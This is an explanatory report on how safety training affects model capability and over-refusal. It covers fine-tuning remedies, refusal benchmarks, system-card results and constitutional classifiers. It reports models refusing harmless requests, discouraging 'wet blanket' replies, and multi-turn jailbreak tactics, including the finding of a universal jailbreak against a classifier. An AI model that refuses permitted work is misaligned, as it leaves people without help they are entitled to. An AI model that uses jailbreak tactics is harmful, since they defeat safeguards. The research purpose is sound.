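The dot product of the two gradients is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, so the two aims conflict. With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary safety step changes the weights by (−0.1, +0.2). The dot product of that change with each gradient gives a fall of about 0.5 in the safety error and a rise of about 0.1 in the general error.

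The general gradient in this example has length 1, so the projected gradient is

g_safety − (g_safety · g_general) × g_general = (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The new step changes the weights by (−0.16, +0.12). To a first approximation, this leaves the general error unchanged, since 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0. The safety error still falls by 0.4, four fifths of the reduction from the original step.

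A real model has billions of weights and many skills. Sun and colleagues represented those skills with two gradients, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each calculated from at most 200 examples. They recalculated both every few steps because the gradients change as the weights change. Training took about three hours, compared with just under two for ordinary fine-tuning and just over four for fine-tuning with general examples mixed in.

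On Qwen, projection recovered 5.7 of the 7 IFEval points lost and gave up 3.1 points on StrongReject. On Llama, it recovered 3.1 of 10.2 points and gave up 2.5. Neither result is a Pareto improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, but both are far better trade-offs than weight averaging produced.

Projection protects only the skills represented in its general examples. In one comparison, examples of helpful answers improved the model's score on a helpfulness test but did little for factual accuracy, while examples about truthfulness restored accuracy but left the model worse at following instructions. Ordinary safety fine-tuning cut Qwen's score on AdvGLUE, a test with deliberately altered sentences, from 77.6 to 69.5, and projection raised it only to 69.7. Developers who leave a skill out of the examples may not notice its loss before users do.

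### Safety examples in the model's own words

If unfamiliar answers cause the damage, a developer could train the model on answers it writes itself. But the model needs this training because it tends to comply with harmful requests. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) address this by adding an instruction to each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes a chain of thought and a refusal in its own style. It answers harmless requests without the instruction. A separate safety classifier filters out unsafe responses, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest, with the added instruction removed.

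Lee and colleagues split the divergence of a set of training answers into two parts:

total divergence = −log(a) + divergence from the model's own acceptable answers

Here a is the share of the model's unprompted answers that are acceptable. In the earlier example the model was right 40% of the time, so −log(0.4), or 0.92, was unavoidable. The textbook added 1.39 because its style differed from the model's. Examples the model writes itself can avoid most of that 1.39, though the instruction to refuse may bring some of it back by changing how the model phrases its refusals.

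Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on several safety datasets, always with low-rank updates. The harmful-answer column below averages their three tests of harmful requests, and the next column shows refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. The reasoning score averages four math and science tests.

| Model and safety data | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
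|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, before | 62.6% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 30.7% | 83.6% | 40.6% |
| SafeChain | 60.4% | 0.0% | 39.9% |
| Written by the model itself | 37.4% | 6.4% | 44.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, before | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| DirectRefusal | 26.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| SafeChain | 49.6% | 1.6% | 60.9% |
| Written by the model itself | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4% |

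Training on the model's own examples left its reasoning score within a point of where it started and barely increased over-refusal. In the larger model, it also led to the fewest harmful answers of the three datasets. But more than a fifth of the answers to harmful requests were still harmful, so the trade-off is good but the resulting level of safety is modest.

DirectRefusal lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score by less than a point, compared with 31 points for s1.1-32B. The models and training settings differ, so it is hard to say why the drop was smaller. The training still damaged the smaller model, which now refused most harmless requests that looked dangerous. Huang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and their models may well have had the same problem.

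A developer who already has a good safety dataset can ask the model being trained to rephrase it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had s1.1-7B restate each chain of thought and each refusal in its own words, then trained it on the result. They kept the original text where the model rambled or commented on the task instead of rephrasing.

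| Safety data | Reasoning score, original wording | Reasoning score, reworded | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time. Rewording the examples recovered most of the reasoning lost to DirectRefusal and more than half of that lost to R1-ACT, with little or no loss of safety. It helped much less with STAR-1, whose examples already contained careful reasoning written by a larger model. Part of the gain on DirectRefusal may therefore come from replacing its single repeated thought with real reasoning, regardless of style.

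Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning got worse as they added more safety examples in the original wording, and improved as they raised the share of reworded ones. Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it could already recognize harmful requests and mainly needed a few examples to start refusing them. If so, some of the loss in these experiments came from training far longer than necessary.

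Even with rewording, the model lost 9 to 16 points of reasoning. Xie and colleagues updated all the weights, while Lee and colleagues used low-rank updates, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

*SAVeR²*, the most elaborate remedy, combines several of these ideas. It first fine-tunes a reasoning model on safe responses to just 100 harmful prompts, then trains it by reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests, mathematics, programming and other problems. A computer can check a mathematical answer or run a program. For harmful requests, GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. The researchers call all these rewards verifiable, but a grade from another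 model is less reliable than an automatic check of a mathematical answer.

*SAVeR²* also uses gradient projection, but it alters a safety update only when the update conflicts with the reasoning gradient. The earlier method removes the shared part even when the two agree, and so loses any improvement that safety training would have brought to the general skill.

These are the results for three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The general score is the average of five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The safety score is the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

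| Parameters | General score before | General score after | Safety score before | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% | 56.0% | 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 53.2% | 98.4% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 56.0% | 100.0% |

On average, the loss nearly vanished or became a small gain, while safety improved greatly. But some individual scores fell. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the largest of the three models lost 3.1 points on MMLU.

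The comparison also makes the method look better than it is, because the models practiced mathematics and programming during safety training and the "before" models had not had that extra practice. A fairer baseline would be a model given the same practice without the safety requests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on MATH-500 and 33.7% on LiveCodeBench with the full method, 90.6% and 30.1% without the practice problems, and 90.6% and 32.5% without the projection. The practice problems and the projection both seem to help, though differences this small could be partly chance.

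The same experiments include a rough test of *RL's Razor* on safety data. Ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarded only for safe responses, lowered the three models' general ability by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points, from smallest to largest. Supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered it by 2.5, 4.0 and 4.7 points. Reinforcement learning caused a smaller loss at every size, but at 7 and 14 billion parameters it also produced a less safe model on average, so part of its advantage may reflect weaker safety training.

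### How much of the loss remains

In 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* concluded that even with mitigation, models slightly lost general performance. It based this on two earlier papers. In one of them, Lin and colleagues tested models of about 3 and 7 billion parameters and acknowledged that they had not fully eliminated the loss.

The best of the later methods have kept the average loss below one point in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and they also improved resistance to harmful requests. This is progress from the losses of 7 to 31 points that Huang and colleagues measured. But no method has been shown to preserve every skill, and the results closest to zero are averages over four or five tests. *THINKSAFE* still recorded small average losses in the two Qwen3 models above. *SAVeR²* reported average gains, but its models also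 got extra practice on the skills it tested.

There is little evidence on very large models. Sun and colleagues applied *SAVeR²* to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses whose reasoning correctly identified the risks rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's score on MMLU, the only general test they compared, fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.3%, so size and a careful method together did not completely prevent a loss of general capability.

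Over-refusal is a larger remaining problem. In a separate comparison in *SAVeR²*, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless requests to the training data, with rewards for answering them, lowered the refusal rate to 22.3% but also lowered the safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. Mathematics and programming scores don't measure these refusals, so a developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that safety training now had almost no downside.

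## Refusal of harmless requests: how far it fell, and whether safety held

Researchers began to measure refusals of harmless requests systematically in 2023, when Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published XSTest. It has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words or subjects, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also includes 200 similar but harmful prompts, such as a request for a gram of coke, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts alone.

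With Meta's original system prompt, its chat model Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and partly refused another 22%. Without it, outright refusals fell to 14%. A model from Mistral refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it also answered a good share of the harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues thought the models were reacting to particular words and missing what the rest of the sentence meant.

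OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts. A language model wrote them by turning harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious. Three other language models then voted on whether each prompt was harmless, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Cui and colleagues ran more than two dozen models on a harder subset of these prompts and on a set of toxic ones. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

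### What a correlation across models can't show

The rank correlation between the two kinds of refusal is 0.89, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. The two orders are therefore close, but this does not prove that a developer who wants fewer unnecessary refusals has to accept more harmful answers.

But the correlation compares finished models, each with a refusal threshold that its developer chose. If all the models were about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and differed mainly in how cautious their developers made them, they would lie along a single trade-off curve and the correlation would be close to 1. That would not show whether better training could shift the curve. The correlation also depends only on how the models rank, so if every developer halved its model's over-refusal with no loss of safety, the ranks would stay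 the same and the correlation would still be 0.89.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, contains a small example. Anthropic gave five models 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones that touch on security, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each model worked as a coding agent with the usual tools and received every request ten times.

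| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% |

The rank correlation between refusing malicious requests and failing to help with permitted ones is 0.8 here, close to the OR-Bench figure. Yet Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both measures, as did Opus 4.8 compared with Sonnet 5. So one model can be much better than another on both measures even when the correlation across the group is strong.

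The table compares different models, so it can't show what any one training method does. Showing that requires comparing two versions of a model that differ in their safety training. Since 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI have published four methods that they said improved the balance between safety and usefulness.

### Replacing human judgments of harm with written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) responded to a problem with RLHF. When crowdworkers pick the less harmful of two answers, an evasive reply is a safe choice, because declining to discuss a subject seldom hurts anyone. A model trained on these choices learns to be evasive.

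In the method's first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. The developers then ask it to criticize its answer against a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model judges which fits a principle better. If the judge gives the first answer an 80% probability of being the better fit, a preference model learns to favor that answer with 80% probability. The training signal for helpfulness still comes from human judgments, and the developers then apply ordinary reinforcement learning.

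Crowdworkers then talked to the resulting assistants and to ones trained by RLHF, and chose between their answers. Anthropic turned these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models scored higher on harmlessness, which Anthropic called a Pareto improvement.

The claim is reasonable, but the harmlessness score measured more than safety. Anthropic had told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so a model could raise its score by engaging with a request. The experiment shows that models could become less evasive without crowdworkers judging them more harmful. It is weaker evidence about refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, because neither score counted them. Anthropic also found that models trained for too long became preachy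 and added stock phrases of reassurance to their answers.

### Rewarding the right kind of answer

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) penalize unnecessary refusals directly. The developers first decide what kind of answer each type of request should get. A request for help with a crime gets a short refusal, a message about self-harm gets a sympathetic reply that withholds dangerous detail, and a harmless request gets an answer. They then write simple statements that can be true or false of an answer, for instance that it refuses, that it lectures the user or that it contains forbidden information. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a weighted sum of these estimates goes into the reward:

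total reward = score from the ordinary reward model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the probability that a statement about the answer is true, and each w is that statement's weight in the reward. The statement that the answer refuses has a negative weight if the request is harmless and a positive weight if it is criminal. Lecturing the user in response to a criminal request lowers the reward. When the policy changes, the developers can rewrite the statements and refit the weights, which is quicker than collecting new human judgments.

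OpenAI reported a score of 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback about safety. The score, known as F1, combines two percentages:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of answers that were not unsafe and b is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. The rule-based model scored about 97% on both. The model trained on human feedback gave almost no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of the harmless requests.

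A single combined score does not show how safety and usefulness each changed. The model with the better F1 score was about 3 points less safe and 12 points more useful. Many developers would accept that trade, but it is not a Pareto improvement. Rule-based rewards look better against a model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers about 13% of the time and refused about 2% of harmless requests. They cut unsafe answers by 10 points and added roughly one point of over-refusal, so they clearly separated harmful from harmless requests better.

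### Teaching the model the policy itself

The first two methods train the model on examples and rewards, from which it has to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024 and used for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering.

To make the training data, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant part of the policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, also given the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps only the good ones. It then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that the model has to recall the rules from memory. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a grader with access to the policy scores the model's answers. OpenAI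 hid the chain of thought from this grader to avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looks good.

Optimists expect a model that works out what the user wants to answer fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones. The results OpenAI published with o1-preview, its first reasoning model, fit that expectation. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, o1-preview complied 97.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o.

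That is a large Pareto improvement on these tests. But o1-preview differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training. It could reason at length, which might have helped with ambiguous requests whatever policy it had learned. Reasoning alone is evidently not enough, since the open reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested became much more willing to answer harmful questions after reasoning training. The gain more likely came from combining reasoning with safety training.

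### Grading the answer instead of the request

All three methods still sort requests into those a model should answer and those it should refuse, though rule-based rewards allow for a middle category. Sorting works poorly when the same question could come from a student or an attacker. OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5 in 2025, using a training signal that doesn't depend on guessing the user's intent. One grader scores how safe the answer is under the policy, another scores how helpful it is, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

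Here is how that might work for a dual-use question in chemistry. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without the dangerous steps | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

Because the scores are multiplied, the model can't make up for a dangerous answer by being very helpful, and it gains little by refusing everything. It scores best by giving as much help as the policy allows, which may mean explaining the principle and leaving out the quantities.

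OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing products. In both, it reported better safety, especially on dual-use requests, and substantially more helpful answers. When the model made a mistake, the harm was less severe, as one would expect if the model tends to withhold the most dangerous details even when it misjudges the user.

This approach makes over-refusal harder to measure. If a model answers a chemist's question but leaves out the quantities the chemist needs, a test that counts refusals will record a success. Some of the fall in over-refusal could therefore be a change from useless refusals to partly useful answers. That is still an improvement for most users, but a smaller one than the fall in the refusal rate suggests.

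### GPT-6 Astra and a threshold that depends on the user

By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming a Pareto improvement from one flagship model to the next. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The test requests came from real use and from people trying to provoke bad behavior. The overview gives no rates for either improvement, so it doesn't show how large they were. It does report that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks, which makes it less likely that OpenAI reduced refusals just by making the model more permissive.

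OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so refusals now depend on the user as well as the request. If the flags are accurate, ordinary users can have a lenient threshold and suspicious ones a strict threshold, which is better than any single threshold for everyone. If the flags are poor, a small group of innocent people will have more of their harmless requests refused. This could affect how to read later figures, because an average over all users would barely show those refusals.

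### A shift of the curve on claude.ai

For each new model, Anthropic publishes the share of responses to harmful requests that did not help with the harm, and how often the model refused sensitive but harmless requests. This makes it possible to check whether safety held as refusals fell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports both measures for single requests in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy.

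Each model was tested in two settings. The first was the API, which developers use to build their own products, with no system prompt. The second was claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, with a system prompt that includes safety instructions. Neither setting included safety classifiers.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless responses to harmful requests, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
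|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | not offered | not offered |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

On claude.ai, Fable 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests and its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 0.34%, a drop well outside the error margins of 0.08 and 0.06 points. The rate of harmless responses to harmful requests stayed level, at 99.54% and then 99.53%. Given the error margins, the true rate could have fallen by about a tenth of a point, but no more.

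The change would mean 2,500 fewer refusals per million sensitive but harmless requests, and about one extra harmful response per 10,000 harmful requests. Strictly, the 0.01-point fall in safety means this is not a Pareto improvement, but the fall is far too small to distinguish from chance. Separation (d′), calculated with the formula from signal detection theory, rose from about 5.1 to 5.3. These figures are rough, because Anthropic counts a safe partial answer as harmless and the formula was made for refusals. Still, this looks like a shift of the curve, and it is a clearer case than most of the published claims.

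Anthropic changed both the model and the system prompt between the two versions, so either change could have caused the improvement. Two months later, it replaced Fable 5.1 with a newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures are no longer for its latest release.

The comparison also works only within a single system card. In June, Fable 5 scored 98.51% for harmless responses and 0.49% for over-refusal on claude.ai. In September, the same model scored 99.54% and 0.59% because Anthropic had updated its tests. Comparing the June figures for Fable 5 with the September figures for Fable 5.1 would therefore show a full point of safety improvement that never happened, and would understate the fall in over-refusal.

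### The same model without a system prompt

On the API, however, over-refusal fell from 0.03% with Mythos 5 to zero with Fable 5.1, while the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response fell from 97.09% to 94.67%. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards around it, and Anthropic ran these tests without those safeguards. Per 10,000 requests of each kind, the new model refused three fewer harmless requests and gave 242 more responses that helped with the harm in some way, almost doubling the failure rate on harmful requests.

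This is clearly not a Pareto improvement, but the underlying trade-off may not have worsened. Fable 5.1 may just be at a more lenient point on the same trade-off curve. If it separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before, its true over-refusal rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one request in 10,000. A measured rate of zero is compatible with both that rate and one several times lower. Over-refusal was so close to zero that more leniency could barely reduce it, so any extra leniency shows up almost entirely as a loss of safety.

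Anthropic traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The new model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. In one case, it would not name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, and people who work in harm reduction might well consider some of them good answers. Anthropic says it deliberately grades conservatively, but it graded the older models by the same test, so strict grading can't by itself explain why the new one did worse.

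A pattern like this is also a predictable weakness of training a model to help as far as it safely can, because a partial answer, unlike a flat refusal, might contain operational detail.

The system prompt on claude.ai corrected most of this. It cut Fable 5.1's failures on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. Failures also fell and refusals also rose for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Separation between harmful and harmless requests changed little, from about 4.9 to 4.8 for Opus 5 and from about 4.4 to 4.6 for Sonnet 5. The prompt therefore mainly moved the threshold for refusing, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found with other models.

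Whether safety held therefore depends on the product. On claude.ai, the model refused fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe. A company that builds on the API without writing its own safety instructions got a model that refuses almost no harmless requests but answers harmful ones more often.

### Sonnet 5: more refusals of both kinds

Over-refusal has not fallen with every release. In the coding test from June, Sonnet 5's refusal rate on malicious requests was almost 16 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6's, but its rate of helping with permitted requests was almost 6 points lower. It was about three times as likely as Sonnet 4.6 to fail to help a developer who asked it to run a network scan or analyze the output of a security test.

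Very little of the gain in safety seems to have come from better judgment. Separation was about 2.7 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.8 for Sonnet 5, a difference that could easily be chance with 61 requests of each kind. The threshold fell from 0.60 to about zero, which means Sonnet 5 had mostly moved along the curve toward caution.

Results were worse still for ordinary requests without a system prompt, where Anthropic reported that harmless responses to harmful requests fell from 97.71% for Sonnet 4.6 to 96.65% for Sonnet 5, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.40% to 0.59%. Both changes exceeded the error margins. Both measures seem to have worsened because the model's behavior changed differently on different subjects. The extra harmful responses were mostly about illegal drugs and sometimes included specific doses. The extra refusals were mostly about explosives, including questions about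 safety procedures and regulations. A single average can't show that a model has become too lenient on one subject and too strict on another, and no single adjustment of the threshold would fix both problems.

Later tests make the coding result look milder. When Anthropic ran an updated version of the test in September, Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of malicious requests and helped with 96.9% of permitted ones. Sonnet 4.6 wasn't included, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the two models would remain on the updated test.

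Anthropic's next models reversed this trend. In the September test, Opus 5 helped with 99.7% of permitted requests but refused only 83.6% of malicious ones, the lowest refusal rate of the four models compared. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model helped with permitted security tasks more often, and refused malicious ones less often, than any other model Anthropic had evaluated. Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of permitted requests and refused 90.3% of malicious ones, close to the 99.0% and 90.7% of Mythos 5.

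In coding, recent models seem to have traded helpfulness against safety, in one direction and then the other, rather than steadily improving at both. The trade-off remains, but the stakes have changed since 2023. Models now help with nearly all the permitted requests in this test and differ mainly in how many malicious ones they refuse. That variation may be partly deliberate. Anthropic puts separate safeguards around its most capable models in cybersecurity, and a developer with such safeguards has less reason to make the model itself strict.

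### Harm that builds up over a conversation

The rates near 99.5% are for single requests. A person with bad intentions can start with innocent questions and work up to the harmful one, or claim to be writing a novel. To test for this, Anthropic has a Claude model play a user who follows a script of personas and tactics, and measures the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

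Scores are lower here, and safety held less well. On the API, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 comparable to Mythos 5 overall but worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers reading the transcripts found that the new model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic exercise. In conversations about child safety, it behaved appropriately 84% of the time, compared with 89% for Mythos 5, but the margins of error are 5 or 6 points, so the difference could be chance. On claude.ai, it scored 100%.

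Conversations about suicide and self-harm give a clearer reason not to treat low over-refusal as success. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic reported some regressions in how they handled these conversations. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of them and Mythos 5 in 54%, compared with 70% for the earlier Mythos Preview. The margins of error are around 14 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. On claude.ai, Fable 5 reached 96%. The single-request version of the test showed almost no sign of the problem, since Fable 5 gave harmless responses 99.34% of the time on the API and refused no harmless requests.

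This weakens Fable 5.1's good result on claude.ai less than its result on the API, because the system prompt also improved behavior in long conversations. But the claude.ai result supports only a fairly narrow claim about single requests in a product whose developer controls the instructions.

### Caution that doesn't count as refusal

A model can also be overcautious without refusing anything. One of Anthropic's bias tests describes two people, such as an old one and a young one at a book club, and asks which of them is forgetful. In half of the questions, the text doesn't include the answer, so the right response is that it can't be determined. In the other half, the text states the answer.

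On questions whose answer was stated in the passage, Sonnet 4.6 was right 88.1% of the time and Sonnet 5 only 72.4%, although Sonnet 5 is newer and generally more capable. Nearly all of the difference came from Sonnet 5 saying that the answer could not be determined. On questions the passage didn't answer, Sonnet 5 improved only from 97.5% to 98.6%. The refusal rate reflects neither change. Mythos 5 scored 84.5% and 99.9% on the two sets, so avoiding stereotypes doesn't require a loss this large.

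Anthropic also noted that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which technically answer the user but discourage, dismiss or moralize at them.

Refusal rates also vary widely with the choice of harmless requests. Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of Anthropic's sensitive requests on the API, none of 300 harmless requests about elections, and 4.7% of prompts asking for one side of a political question, the lowest rate of the three models compared on those prompts. The models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused legitimate requests for help with system hardening far more often. The large drop in refusals since XSTest applies to the kind of prompt XSTest contains, where a dangerous word has an innocent meaning. The remaining refusals are concentrated in subjects such as explosives and computer security, where a request may or may not be innocent and the people who most need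 an answer often work in safety.

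## Safety classifiers on the most capable models: a cost that returned and was then reduced

Recent models can safely refuse very few requests partly because they are no longer the only safeguard. Anthropic also runs safety classifiers around its most capable models, and these have drawbacks of their own. Their history is a good test of whether safety-capability trade-offs return when a model gains a capability worth withholding.

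### How a classifier's threshold sets its cost

A safety classifier scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. Some harmless exchanges score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Loosening the threshold reduces false positives but lets more harmful exchanges through, as happens when a model is made to refuse less often. A drop in false positives therefore doesn't by itself show that the classifier has improved.

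Harmful requests are also rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a classifier that blocks 98% of harmful requests and only 2% of harmless ones will block 98 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless. A single accuracy figure does not show this. In 2025, Anthropic began using a classifier to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described as 96% accurate in testing. The other 4% could be missed weapons questions, blocked questions from students or some of each.

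Where should the threshold be? Write p for the probability that a request is harmful, M for the damage from answering a harmful request and F for the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If allowing a harmful request does 999 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a more capable model makes the damage from a harmful request a hundred times worse, the threshold drops to about 0.001%, and the classifier blocks many more harmless requests even though it is as accurate as before. So a safety trade-off can return as soon as a capability becomes dangerous.

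### Constitutional Classifiers and their falling price

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of what to allow and what to block, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers use a language model to turn the list into many example requests and answers, then train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. When the rules change, the developers generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

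Hired testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works on nearly every forbidden question. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The hired testers' failure is weaker evidence about this version, though, because they had attacked the prototype, and a participant in a later public challenge did find a universal jailbreak.

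The next generation, from January 2026, cut the extra computing to about 1% and refusals of harmless requests to 0.05%. Most of the reduction in computing came from screening in two stages. A check that takes very little computing uses the model's internal activity to screen everything, and a more demanding classifier runs only on what it flags. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system found no universal jailbreak. In Leike's terms, the performance tax fell from roughly 24% to 1% within a year, with no sign that safety had suffered.

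This case strongly supports the optimists. But both refusal rates are averages over all traffic, and most people never ask about pathogens, so the averages could hide a much higher refusal rate among those who do.

### What biologists saw before Fable 5

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on protein-design tasks, where they were likely to be most common. The researchers, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 tasks. A typical one is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target protein, a common first step toward a drug. Each task has three versions with different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a protein that is a toxin or comes from an organism under special US controls. In May 2026, the researchers ran all 141 prompts five times on each of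 19 models.

Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. If the others refused 20% of the time, for instance, Anthropic's models would refuse about 84% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 78 after accounting for differences between individual models.

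Weidener and colleagues think most of these refusals came from the system around Anthropic's models rather than the models themselves. The evidence is indirect but consistent. The stated reason for 99.8% of the refusals was a safety policy, given in a few standard wordings. In a smaller test with four other system prompts, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other companies. Changing the system prompt should affect a model's own refusals but might not affect those triggered by a classifier outside the model.

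The study also measured how well each model distinguished the tasks, using

J = share of dual-use tasks refused − share of ordinary tasks refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing gets a J of 0. The most restrictive model, Kimi K2.6, refused about 95% of all prompts. Since each version makes up a third of the prompts, it must have refused at least 85% of the ordinary ones, so its J can't be above about 0.15. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. It and all four Anthropic models also refused all 15 of the separate prompts that any safe model should refuse. In this test, therefore, a model could refuse the plainly harmful requests without heavily refusing ordinary biology.

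Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than earlier versions. Its J was 65% lower, and it was no better at catching dual-use tasks, so it must have refused more ordinary tasks, fewer dual-use ones, or both.

However, J counts refusing a dual-use task as a success, even though the dual-use tasks in the benchmark are also legitimate research. A protein that binds a bacterial toxin, for example, might become an antidote. A high J shows that a system can tell sensitive biology from ordinary biology, which is useful, but a vaccine researcher would still be blocked.

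### Fable 5 launches with biology switched off

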